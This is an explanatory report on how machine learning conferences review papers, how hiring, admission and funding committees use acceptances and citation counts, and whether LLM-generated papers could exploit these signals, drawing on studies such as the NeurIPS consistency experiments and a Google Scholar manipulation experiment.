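# Can LLM-generated papers game peer review and reputation signals in machine learning?

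## How do machine learning conferences review papers, and what is an acceptance used for?

Researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, compete to publish at a handful of annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each conference uses peer review, in which other researchers volunteer to read the submissions and recommend which ones to accept. Accepted papers are published in the conference's proceedings, and authors list them on their CVs, where people who hire researchers, admit doctoral students and award grants see them.

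Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, have made papers far easier to produce. The programme chairs who run reviewing at the ICLR conference wrote, in explaining their 2027 rules, that AI can now generate "paper-shaped objects" even for people who cannot understand or verify the main claims. Whether such papers get accepted, and whether acceptance then brings their authors jobs and money, depends on how reviewing works and what people take an acceptance to mean.

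### From submission to decision

ICLR is a convenient example because it does much of its reviewing in public. Under its 2027 guidelines, authors upload an abstract in September and the full paper a few days later, through a website called OpenReview. The main text can be at most nine pages long and must leave out the authors' names. Authors may attach appendices of any length, but reviewers don't have to read them.

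The organisers first check for reasons to reject a paper without judging its scientific merit, which is called desk rejection. A main text over the page limit is enough, as is anything that reveals who the authors are. A paper can also be rejected for breaking the reciprocal reviewing rule, which says that if any author has already published at a recognised venue, one of the authors must sign up to review at least three other submissions. In the previous round, ICLR (2026) also desk rejected papers with fabricated references, meaning citations to works that do not exist or whose details are badly wrong. Software flagged suspect papers, and at least three people looked at each one before the chairs acted.

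The remaining papers go to reviewers, who have bid for the ones they would like to read. Reviewers do not need much experience. ICML asks for two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author and research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student, while ICLR asks for one accepted paper. ICML aims to give each reviewer five or six submissions. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, analysed the reviews from 2024 and 2025 and found that a submission typically had three to five reviewers; about two-thirds had exactly four. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

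On the review form in the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers write a summary of the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their confidence in their assessment from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Only the description of level 5 includes careful checking. A paper can therefore receive four favourable, honest reviews without anyone having verified its proofs.

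Authors then reply to the reviews in a rebuttal. ICLR lets them post a revised paper as well, while NeurIPS allows only a written response. Kargaran and colleagues found that 75% of individual review scores at ICLR 2025 stayed the same, 23% rose and about 1% fell. Of the papers whose average score rose, 56% were accepted, compared with 8% of those whose average stayed the same. That gap cannot all be credited to good arguments, because score changes cluster among borderline papers, where a single point can decide the outcome, and the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores.

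The decision falls mainly to the area chair, a senior volunteer who weighs the reviews and the authors' reply, leads a discussion hidden from the authors, and writes a recommendation called a meta-review. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers told area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". Area chairs can overrule the reviewers, but according to the NeurIPS handbook this is rare when the reviewers are unanimous, and the area chair should then write a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs check that their area chairs apply the same standard. At ICLR, senior area chairs and programme chairs also discuss borderline papers and papers where the area chair wants to go against the reviewers.

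ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers desk rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 reached a decision. (These categories add up to 59 more than the total, which the chairs do not explain.) Of the papers that reached a decision, 5,355 were accepted, or 38.9%. The official acceptance rate is 27.4% because it counts all submissions. Both rates are legitimate, but anyone comparing conferences or estimating a weak paper's chances needs to know which one they are using.

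### Who knows whose name

Reviewing at all three conferences is double-blind, meaning reviewers do not see the authors' names and authors do not see the reviewers'. Reviewers can still learn who wrote a paper, because authors may post their papers online under their own names before or during review. ICML tells reviewers not to look for these preprints but admits that it cannot enforce this. At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and the chairs reset every score to its value before the rebuttal and gave each paper a new area chair.

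After decisions, ICLR publishes every submission with its authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, keeps the reviewers anonymous, and lets authors choose whether to make a rejected paper public. A researcher who sends ten poor papers to NeurIPS and gets one accepted can therefore keep the nine rejections private, whereas at ICLR all nine would stay online under the researcher's name. ICLR's chairs consider their policy especially valuable now that AI makes papers easy to produce. They argue that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand publicly behind what they submit.

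### Conferences, journals and the different bars

Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals and use conferences for talks. In computer science, Kargaran and colleagues write, citing several earlier studies, conference publications carry "disproportionate weight". Machine learning conferences peer review full articles and, because they follow a fixed calendar, give authors a decision within months. Journals review on a rolling schedule and attract less attention. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in the programme for its 2026 meeting, partly, it said, to increase their visibility.

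"Accepted at NeurIPS" can mean different things depending on the track. Main track reviewers ask whether research is sound, clear, original and important. The position paper track takes arguments about what the field should do. Under the 2026 NeurIPS call, authors may support a position with reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of literature, and reviewers judge significance by whether the paper contributes to a current debate or one that should be happening. The track is new and its standards are still changing. In its first year, about 35% of reviewers were unresponsive (NeurIPS, 2026), and the organisers had to find emergency reviewers to get every paper the promised minimum of three reviews (NeurIPS, 2025). For the second year, they put more weight on how well authors argue a position and less on whether it will start a discussion.

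Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually on one topic, with lower standards for acceptance. They generally publish no proceedings, so authors can present early work there and submit it to a main track later. The call for *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, a workshop on how AI is changing academic publishing, invited papers of four or nine pages and allowed one month between the deadline and the decisions. A workshop acceptance involves some peer review, but it is weak evidence that the main track would accept the same paper.

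Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether at least some readers would want to know the findings. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a paper that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its significance is modest. The editors award certifications to stronger papers. They define "Outstanding" as equivalent to a best paper award at a top conference, and "Featured" as marking a paper that would probably have earned a prominent slot at one. In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the editors announced that from January 2027 they will expect much more ambitious projects than they did one or two years ago, since AI lets people do more with the same effort.

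### What an acceptance is for

ICLR's chairs give four reasons for reviewing papers. The one they rank highest is that the community needs a procedure for deciding which findings deserve broad attention, because no individual can read everything. Review also improves the work, both through the comments and because authors prepare more carefully when they know that experts will read it. It gives research credibility with outsiders who cannot judge the technical merit but must still make policy, business or personal decisions. Finally, it helps institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. The importance of research may take years to show, and a publication gives those institutions some evidence to use in the meantime.

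The chairs also distinguish correctness from significance, which a single accept-or-reject decision combines. A paper is correct if convincing evidence supports its main claims, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs consider correctness mostly objective, though sometimes extremely laborious to verify, and significance entirely subjective, a matter of the community's shared taste. With its two questions, TMLR in effect tests correctness in full but requires only a little significance. A generated paper could fail on either count. The chairs think current AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their results are right, which would be a failure of significance. Errors of correctness are harder for reviewers to catch because finding them takes patient checking, and the NeurIPS confidence scale lets reviewers report that they skipped it.

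An acceptance is a reputation signal, meaning a visible fact that people take as evidence of a researcher's quality. Citation counts and the names of prestigious venues are also reputation signals. A headline metric reduces such signals to a number, and the most important one in machine learning is the count of accepted papers. Conferences themselves use this count to select reviewers. One accepted paper at a listed venue qualifies a person to review for ICLR, and ICML's standard is two papers.

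Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to aim at it. ICLR's rules offer an example. At the 2026 conference, papers with no author on the reviewing committee did badly, and even those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of the rest. An experienced co-author was therefore a fair sign of a better paper. For 2027, the conference limited each researcher to one submission without a co-author qualified to review. The chairs acknowledged that this gives qualified people a reason to peddle "gift authorships" on work they did not do. Each gift authorship makes an experienced co-author a less reliable sign of quality. The chairs reported no actual cases, but asked anyone who learned of one to write to them.

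### Machine-made papers and the two meanings of gaming

"AI-generated" can describe very different amounts of machine work. In an AI-assisted paper, a researcher has the idea, runs the experiments and checks the results, then asks a language model to tidy the English or fix some code. In a generated paper, the text, and often the experiments, came mainly from an AI system. Someone may have typed a request, done no research and submitted the result. Or a researcher may have chosen the question and given most of the work to an agent, an AI system that can write and run code over many steps, while carefully directing it and reading what it produced. Because the term covers both cases, it matters a good deal which parts the machine did.

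A paper's prose is the easiest part to inspect and perhaps the least informative. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing proofs and interpreting results, but only recommends that they disclose AI drafting. That priority seems right, because a scientist who struggles with English might have a model write every sentence of an excellent study, while someone else might describe in their own words an experiment they never understood. Rules on AI use also differ, even within one conference. Authors in the NeurIPS main track may use any tool if they take responsibility for the content and do not list an AI system as an author, but in the position paper track, humans must write substantially all of the text.

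Some reviewers follow the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* and decline to review papers whose text appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that peer review assumes the authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them, and that heavily generated prose gives a reviewer less reason to assume this. They concede that the prose is an imperfect signal of how involved the authors were.

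Gaming can also mean two things. One is getting a weak paper past the reviewers, which is a failure of review. The other is using acceptances to gain a reputation the author has not earned, which can happen even when review works as it should. For example, an agent might produce a correct and interesting paper whose named author cannot explain the method. Reviewers who accept it have done their job, which is to judge the paper, but a committee that treats the acceptance as proof of the author's ability is mistaken.

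TMLR's editors complain of this second problem when they write that authors take credit for published work without being able to take responsibility for it. In September 2026 TMLR reported that Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, had asked authors from ten submissions to explain their work. Most could not answer elementary or technical questions about their own research. All ten submissions were already heading for desk rejection, so the interviews don't show how common such authors are among those who get published. Journal and conference review offers little protection against them, because reviewers assess only the paper. Whether the author then benefits from the publication depends on the committee reading their CV, and on whether its members read the papers.

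## Do hiring, admission and funding committees count papers or read them?

Computer scientists who have sat on hiring and admissions committees describe a good deal of paper counting. In *Throwback Thursday*, an essay written in May 2021 and posted almost five years later, machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) recalls a first year on the graduate admissions committee at the University of North Carolina. Many applicants already had several papers at top conferences. Professors are tempted to admit them because students who have published before may start publishing again soon after arriving. Applicants therefore think they must have papers before applying for a PhD, which Raffel calls a perverse incentive.

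Raffel saw the same habit in industry. At Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, managers sent an email after each round of conference decisions congratulating everyone on having "N papers accepted". Committees hiring professors also look at how many papers a candidate has and where they appeared, along with other things such as the quality of the papers, recommendation letters, citation counts and the h-index, which is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Raffel had less experience with tenure and funding decisions but supposed that they work similarly.

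Raffel argues that the only meaningful way to judge researchers is to read their papers, because acceptance is too random a measure and rewards people who keep resubmitting middling papers. Raffel has hired students with no first-author publications, so even in this account, some people who make these decisions consider more than the number of papers.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist and former department chair, repeats a saying that a colleague had heard: "Deans can't read but they can count." In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow adds that computer science professors too often count papers as well. As chair, Fortnow asked each faculty candidate to upload a single paper, so that the department would have only one to read, and is still "not sure it always got read".

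A recent PhD graduate who blogs as siddevic writes in *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* that new hires in theory and machine learning typically have many papers and a couple of standouts, even though people like to say that only good papers matter. The jobs don't usually go to candidates with only a handful of excellent papers. That pattern doesn't prove that committees count papers, since the people who write the best papers may also write the most. All three writers are also critics of the system, working from memory. But Raffel and Fortnow are describing committees and departments they belonged to, and neither had an obvious reason to make them look worse than they were.

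### How a department's rank depends on conference papers

Departments also have a reason to care about how many papers their researchers publish. Raffel complains that the de facto ranking of computer science departments is based only on paper acceptances. This description fits CSRankings, a website that ranks departments by their researchers' papers at selective conferences.

According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, the site divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor with three co-authors gets a quarter of a credit. Papers shorter than six pages receive no credit. The site then totals a department's credits in each research area and combines the totals using a geometric mean. If a department has c₁ credits in the first area, c₂ in the second and so on up to N areas, its score is the Nth root of (c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_N + 1). Adding 1 to each total keeps an area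 with no credits from reducing the score to zero.

Suppose a department has 8 credits in machine learning and 3 in databases. Its score is the square root of (8 + 1) × (3 + 1), which is 6. One of its professors then publishes 20 machine learning papers, each with three co-authors from other universities. These add 20 × ¼ = 5 credits, and the score rises to the square root of 14 × 4, or about 7.5. If the 5 credits had been in databases instead, the score would have risen to the square root of 9 × 9, which is 9, because the formula gives higher scores to departments that are strong across several areas.

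This calculation takes no account of the quality of the 20 papers beyond their acceptance by the conferences. The reasons given in a copy of the FAQ hosted by QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, are that authors can game citation counts and that papers at selective conferences are, on average, cited much more than papers elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence as long as the conferences stay selective, but the average is weak evidence about any one paper.

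To discourage gaming, the designers of CSRankings split credit evenly among co-authors, so a department cannot climb simply by adding names to a paper. But AI systems can now do much of a collaborator's work, and a professor who replaced three human co-authors with AI agents would get four times the credit per paper. This calculation does not show that any professor has done so, or that any department has hired someone to raise its rank. Still, a department that cares about CSRankings would gain from a colleague's generated papers whether or not anyone there had read them.

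### Screening a long list

The best evidence on what committees do comes from confidential documents that Ingvild Reymert obtained from 57 searches for professors at the University of Oslo between 2000 and 2017. The searches were in sociology, physics, economics and informatics (roughly, computer science). Reymert recorded which criteria the assessors used, when they used them, and how much each one mattered to the final ranking. In *How important are bibliometrics in academic recruitment processes?*, a summary for the blog Leiden Madtrics, Reymert reports that metrics mattered a great deal at the start of a search and hardly at all by the end.

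Academic hiring in Norway involves three committees. A selection committee first narrows down the applications, which can exceed 40 for one post, and metrics were its most important criterion. An expert committee of tenured professors then reads the remaining candidates' work in depth, and metrics mattered less than other considerations. The last committee, which ignored metrics, interviews the top candidates about teaching and looks for social skills.

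The fields differed at the expert stage. Sociologists relied most on reading. In physics and informatics, the skills named in the advertisement mattered more than an impressive publication list. For economists, the number of top publications mattered most. When the natural scientists used metrics, they used several, including the number of publications, citation scores and the number of papers in conference proceedings. Reymert found that the use of metrics rose only modestly over the period, and that committees paid attention to the volume of publications throughout.

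In the Oslo process, a long list of generated papers would help a candidate with the first committee, but professors in the field would then read the papers. The greater harm may be to careful researchers with short lists, who could be rejected at the first stage without any expert reading their work. Reymert did not test whether screening removed strong candidates, so we can't tell from this study how often that happened.

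The informatics searches are the closest match to machine learning in any of the systematic studies here, and they are fairly reassuring. But they come from one university, concern professorships, and end in 2017, before language models could write papers. Norwegian universities also formally assign a committee to read candidates' work. Doctoral admissions may be more like the first Oslo stage, with many applicants and little time for each, which is consistent with Raffel's account of professors using past acceptances as a rule of thumb. If so, students competing for their first position in the field get the least careful reading, though this is an inference from Raffel's testimony, since none of the studies in this section looked at doctoral admissions.

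### When experts read the candidates' work

Experts appointed to assess candidates may not rely on reading their work. Swedish universities ask outside referees to assess candidates for academic posts, and Swedish law makes their reports public. Hammarfelt and Rushforth (2016), in *Judging merits in the age of the h-index*, collected 188 of these reports from four universities, covering 2005 to 2014. Of these, 132 were for posts in biomedicine and 56 for posts in economics.

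Hammarfelt and Rushforth found explicit metrics in 82 reports, or 44%, with almost the same share in each field. Referees in biomedicine used citation counts, the h-index and the journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations a journal's articles receive. Economists favoured citation counts and journal rankings. The 44% excludes plain publication counts, because the researchers were looking for more elaborate measures, and phrases such as "top journals" without a figure. The share of referees who counted something must be higher, but the study can't show by how much.

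When a referee assessed 23 candidates for a professorship at Uppsala University, the verdicts matched the candidates' h-indexes almost perfectly, according to Hammarfelt and Rushforth. The referee judged candidates with an h-index of 14 or below not qualified, those from 15 to 20 borderline, those from 21 to 25 qualified, and those from 26 to 33 fully qualified. With so many people to assess, it is hard to believe that the h-index played no part, though the referee may have read everything and reached a similar ranking independently, since good work tends to attract citations.

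Other referees were warier of metrics. Two economists wrote that measures of journal impact could tell "an elephant from a rabbit but not a horse from a cow", but used journal rankings anyway because, they said, economists value the ability to publish in selective journals. A referee in biomedicine looked up citation figures only after forming a view of the candidates, and reported that the figures changed nothing. Another explained that tables of metrics helped keep a long report compact. Hammarfelt and Rushforth take practical reasons like this last one seriously. They argue that referees use metrics to rank candidates when there are too many good ones and too much information about each.

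Machine learning differs from both fields in ways that could make shortcuts more or less common. It has many candidates and papers, which should make shortcuts attractive. But journal impact factors mean little in a field that publishes at conferences, so referees would have to rely on conference names, the number of acceptances or citations instead. The Swedish reports show that experts who must assess a person's research sometimes rely on such figures, but they can't show how often machine learning experts do.

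### Can a longer list hurt?

Powdthavee, Riyanto and Knetsch (2018) found in *Lower-rated publications do lower academics' judgments of publication lists* that extra papers could lower economists' ratings of a publication list, which would not happen if they simply counted papers. An earlier working paper, *Impact of Lower Rated Journals on Economists' Judgments of Publication Lists* (2017), gives the details. The researchers wrote to staff at 44 universities and doctoral students at seven, and 378 people replied, about 16% of those invited. Each saw an imaginary economist's publication list, or a pair of lists, and rated the person's contribution and reputation from 1 (worst possible CV) to 10 (best possible).

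Each short list named eight well-regarded journals, and the matching long list added six lower-ranked ones. In one version, the eight included two of the "top five" journals that economists value most, and in the other they included none. Some respondents saw only one list, while others saw a short list and the matching long one together.

| Publication list | Average rating when seen alone | Average rating when seen side by side |
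|---|---|---|
| Eight good journals, two of them "top five" | 8.1 | 8.03 |
| The same eight plus six lower-ranked | 7.6 | 7.93 |
| Eight good journals, none "top five" | 7.0 | 6.53 |
| The same eight plus six lower-ranked | 6.3 | 6.94 |

Economists who saw only one of the two lists rated the longer one lower, by half a point in one version and 0.7 points in the other. Both differences were statistically significant. Economists who saw the two lists together did not rate the longer one lower. In the version without top-five journals they rated it higher, and that difference was also statistically significant.

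The researchers compare this with an older experiment by Christopher Hsee, in which people offered more money for 24 intact pieces of dinnerware than others offered for a set with 28 intact pieces and 11 broken ones. People who see only one set seem to judge its average quality, while people who see both can tell that the larger set has more usable pieces. The researchers also considered whether respondents had assumed the short list belonged to a younger economist and made allowances. They think the side-by-side ratings are evidence against this, because respondents could have made the same allowance there and evidently did not.

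It matters whether a committee judges candidates one at a time or compares them directly. Powdthavee and colleagues point out that committees may compare finalists directly but mostly choose them by judging one CV at a time. When finalists are being chosen, padding a CV with papers from weak venues could hurt a candidate. This also helps explain why economists in the Oslo searches cared about the number of top publications in particular.

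The experiment suggests that a researcher who padded a CV with generated papers at obscure journals or undemanding workshops might look worse for it, if machine learning researchers share the economists' tastes. It gives no reason to expect the same penalty for generated papers in the main track of NeurIPS or ICML. The penalty came from the names of lesser journals, and a weak paper accepted at a leading conference carries the same conference name as the best paper there. Respondents saw only a list of journals, so the study could not measure how evaluators react when they read a publication and find it poor.

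### Promotion rules and grant reviews

Formal promotion policies also often count publications. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, gathered 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. They gave more weight to countries with more researchers. On that basis, 92% of policies used quantitative measures of research output, and 61% listed the number of publications. Qualitative measures, such as peer review of the work or a written account of its impact on society, appeared in 77%.

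Those percentages overlap, so at least 69% of the weighted policies must have called for both numbers and judgment. A committee can still read the papers when a policy lists publication counts among its criteria. Universities' own policies were more likely than national ones to include some qualitative measure of research, by 89% to 34% in the richer countries that Lim and colleagues group as the Global North. They found fewer differences between disciplines, which makes it a little safer to apply the overall results to computer science.

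An older and narrower study, *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019), searched 864 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. At 40% of the research-intensive universities, at least one document mentioned the journal impact factor or a closely related term. Of all the universities with such a mention, 87% had at least one document that supported using the measure, and none had banned it. One institute at Loyola University multiplied a journal's impact factor by an article's citations to score the article, and told staff that this would encourage the highest-quality research.

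McKiernan and colleagues say that documents cannot show what committees actually do. A committee may ignore a formula in its handbook, or count papers when no rule requires it. The impact factor is also a measure of journals, so these findings bear on machine learning only indirectly, as a sign of how willing universities are to judge work by its venue. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, a review of earlier research, relays one explanation for that willingness. Committee members can't all be experts in a candidate's field, and they often have many candidates to assess, so they save time by checking the prestige of the journals instead of reading the articles. Machine learning departments face the same problem whenever a promotion goes to a university-wide committee that includes, say, chemists and historians.

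Practice varies by institution. Jack Baker, a professor who writes career advice for researchers, works at an institution that explicitly avoids counting citations in hiring and promotion, but he considers such metrics "unfortunately widespread" elsewhere.

The evidence on funding is thinner. Langfeldt, Reymert and Aksnes (2020), in *The role of metrics in peer assessments*, surveyed researchers in cardiology, economics and physics who had reviewed grant proposals or candidates for academic posts. A large majority in every field called metrics important or partly important to those reviews. They particularly emphasized the number of publications, and economists relied on it more than the others did. But when the same researchers were asked what made something the best research in their field, only a fifth gave citation scores or journal impact factors as even part of the reason, as Langfeldt,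 Aksnes and Reymert (2021) report in *Peer review for academic jobs and grants*, their summary for the London School of Economics.

Reviewers generally use a publication count to predict what a person will do next, not as proof of good science. That prediction is reasonable when papers take months of a researcher's own work, but it is less reliable when an AI system did most of the work.

Langfeldt and colleagues also found that reviewers with stronger publication records relied more on metrics, especially when judging grant proposals. Funders who fill their panels with the most prolific and most cited scientists may therefore be choosing the people most inclined to rely on metrics. The survey covered the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden and used self-reports, so reviewers who know that counting is frowned on might have understated how much they do it. No machine learning researchers took part,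 but physicists and cardiologists gave broadly similar answers, so the habit is not limited to one field.

### Citation counts are easy to fake

Evaluators who distrust acceptances may turn to citations, which are supposed to show what other researchers found useful. Most people get citation counts from Google Scholar, a free search engine that builds a profile for each researcher. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote to more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities and asked how they judge candidates for jobs and promotion. Most of those who answered said they consider citations, and over 60% of that group relied mainly on Google Scholar. Academics in computer science, mathematics and engineering, as a group, were more likely to use it than natural scientists.

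Only 574 people replied, fewer than 2% of those contacted, and people with strong feelings about citation counts may have been more likely to respond. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the second half of the study does not depend on them.

Ibrahim and colleagues invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under that name. The papers contained no scientific contribution and cited only one another and nonexistent papers by the same author. The team posted them on Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate, preprint servers that host papers without peer review. They could not open an account for the fictional author on arXiv, the server that machine learning researchers mostly use, because it asks new users for an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from an existing user.

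Google Scholar credited the fictional author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed the author as the 36th most cited researcher on fake news. It also counted citations to the non-existent papers. Authorea deleted the account and its papers after two weeks, but the citations from those papers stayed on the profile. A few papers are enough to reach such totals, because when papers all cite each other, their total citations grow roughly with the square of the number of papers. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 produce 20 × 19 = 380 citations, and 40 papers that each cite the other 39 would produce 1,560.

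The team also bought 50 citations for the same author from a company that advertised a citation "booster". Techdirt's *Is Your Google Scholar Profile Looking A Bit Empty?* gives the price as $300 and the wait as 40 days. Real researchers appear to use such services. Among about 1.6 million profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues found one scientist who had received 2,025 citations in a single year from 45 papers that each cited the scientist 45 times. A committee member glancing at a Google Scholar profile would have trouble noticing this pattern, because the site shows which papers cite an article but not how many of an author's articles each of those papers cites. By the time Richardson (2025) wrote *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, a cat named Larry also had a well-cited profile, and Richardson found no sign that Google had acted on the problem more than a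 year after the study first appeared.

The experiment shows that generated papers can raise a headline citation metric without passing peer review anywhere. Conference acceptances can be gamed too, but citation counts are easier to game, so they are a poor check on acceptances unless the committee looks at who is citing the papers. The experiment did not test whether inflated citations could get someone hired. The fictional author never applied for a job, and a committee that looked up the university would have found that it did not exist.

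### Who did the work?

Even a committee that reads the papers can't always tell who did the work, and this was a problem before AI. Fortnow notes that theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed what. Many papers now include a statement about how the authors used AI. Fortnow expects authors to word these statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once they know committees will use them to judge people.

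Recommendation letters usually come from people who have worked with the candidate, but they are hard to interpret. Computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, according to Fortnow, so readers have to infer the writer's real opinion from the praise. Many letters now also appear to be AI-generated, which makes that harder. Departments may lose a post if they leave it empty this year, so they can't just wait until they understand what AI is doing to research. A group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider only a few recent papers per candidate and test how well the candidate understands them.

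The blogger siddevic worries that if papers lose their value as evidence, academic hiring committees will rely more on a candidate's adviser, university and awards, at least in the short term. Committees have always considered these, but siddevic also expects them to give more weight to personal fame, which gets a paper read and shared because of who wrote it. A candidate with excellent papers but no famous adviser would then depend even more on finding a committee that reads them.

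## What do human reviewers notice, and what do they miss?

Experiments at machine learning conferences suggest that reviewers separate weak papers from good ones better than chance, though many acceptances depend on which reviewers a paper gets. There is much less evidence that reviewers look up references or rerun a paper's experiments. This matters for generated papers because a language model can invent a citation or a result as fluently as it can report a real one.

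### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, wanted to know how often a different set of reviewers would reach a different decision. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two committees, and had both committees review those papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back over the results seven years later. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, and this time the reviewers did not know that a second committee existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report what happened in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

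| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews.)

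Before the 2014 results came in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence guessed 20%, so the overall rate was not very surprising. But the last row of the table alarmed people. Most submissions are rejected by both committees, which makes the process look more consistent than it is for the papers that get in.

An example shows how the two percentages fit together. A conference that accepted 100 papers at the 2021 experiment's acceptance rate of 22.7% would have received about 440 submissions. A second committee of new reviewers would accept about 49 of the same 100 papers and reject the other 51. It would fill those 51 places from the 340 papers the first committee rejected, so each of those would have about a 15% chance of getting in. The remaining 289 papers would be rejected both times.

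If both committees had chosen papers at random, the second would have accepted only about 23 of the 100 papers accepted by the first. Real reviewers accepted 49, about twice as many but far short of full agreement. Across all submissions, two committees choosing at random, each with a 22.7% acceptance rate, would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. Beygelzimer and her co-chairs observed disagreement on 23.0%.

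These figures are uncertain. The last row includes only 87 acceptances from 2014, and Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that a second committee would keep could be from 38% to a little over 60%. In 2021, authors knew that they had two sets of reviewers, and in 50 cases they replied only to the set that had given their paper higher scores. That could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. But the conference eventually accepted only two of those 50 papers, so these cases can't explain many of the 203 conflicts.

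Both experiments also took place before ChatGPT. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores from ICLR to estimate what the same experiment would have shown there. The method fits a statistical model that separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. Huang estimates that the committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method gave 21.9% for the NeurIPS 2021 setting, with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers that reached a decision. Still, peer review seems to have been about this noisy before generated papers arrived.

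### Why committees disagree

Many of the conflicts were close calls. Beygelzimer and her co-chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the area chair thought the other committee was right. If we count near misses as agreement, the 2021 conflict rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

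Cortes and Lawrence offer a more general explanation. They modelled each review score as the sum of the following parts:

score = (what reviewers agree on about the paper) + (how generous this reviewer is in general) + (this reviewer's own opinion of this paper)

The model's estimated variances were 1.28 for the part of a score that reviewers share, 0.24 for how generous or harsh each reviewer is, and 1.27 for opinion that other reviewers do not share. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, the shared part accounts for 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores. Reviewers can disagree without being careless, because people differ over what is new or important. When the 2021 chairs asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed with one another about a third of the time.

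Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both accepted papers based on the number of references. The "shared" half of a review score could therefore reflect both good judgment about the science and any superficial feature that impresses all reviewers.

### Weak papers are easier to recognise than strong ones

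Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers later received. For the 414 papers in the 2014 programme, they found no significant correlation (0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a weak but statistically significant correlation of 0.22. They conclude that reviewing in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

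The second half of that conclusion may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a relationship is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, and easy to inflate. Even so, one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones, so the reviewers missed at least one paper that many researchers found useful.

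The 2021 experiment supports this. Conferences select a few accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight", which look impressive on a CV. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and her colleagues calculate that if the conference had accepted only papers at this level, its choices would have been just 8% better than a lottery, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptances. A higher standard would not obviously keep out generated papers if reviewers can't agree on which papers meet it.

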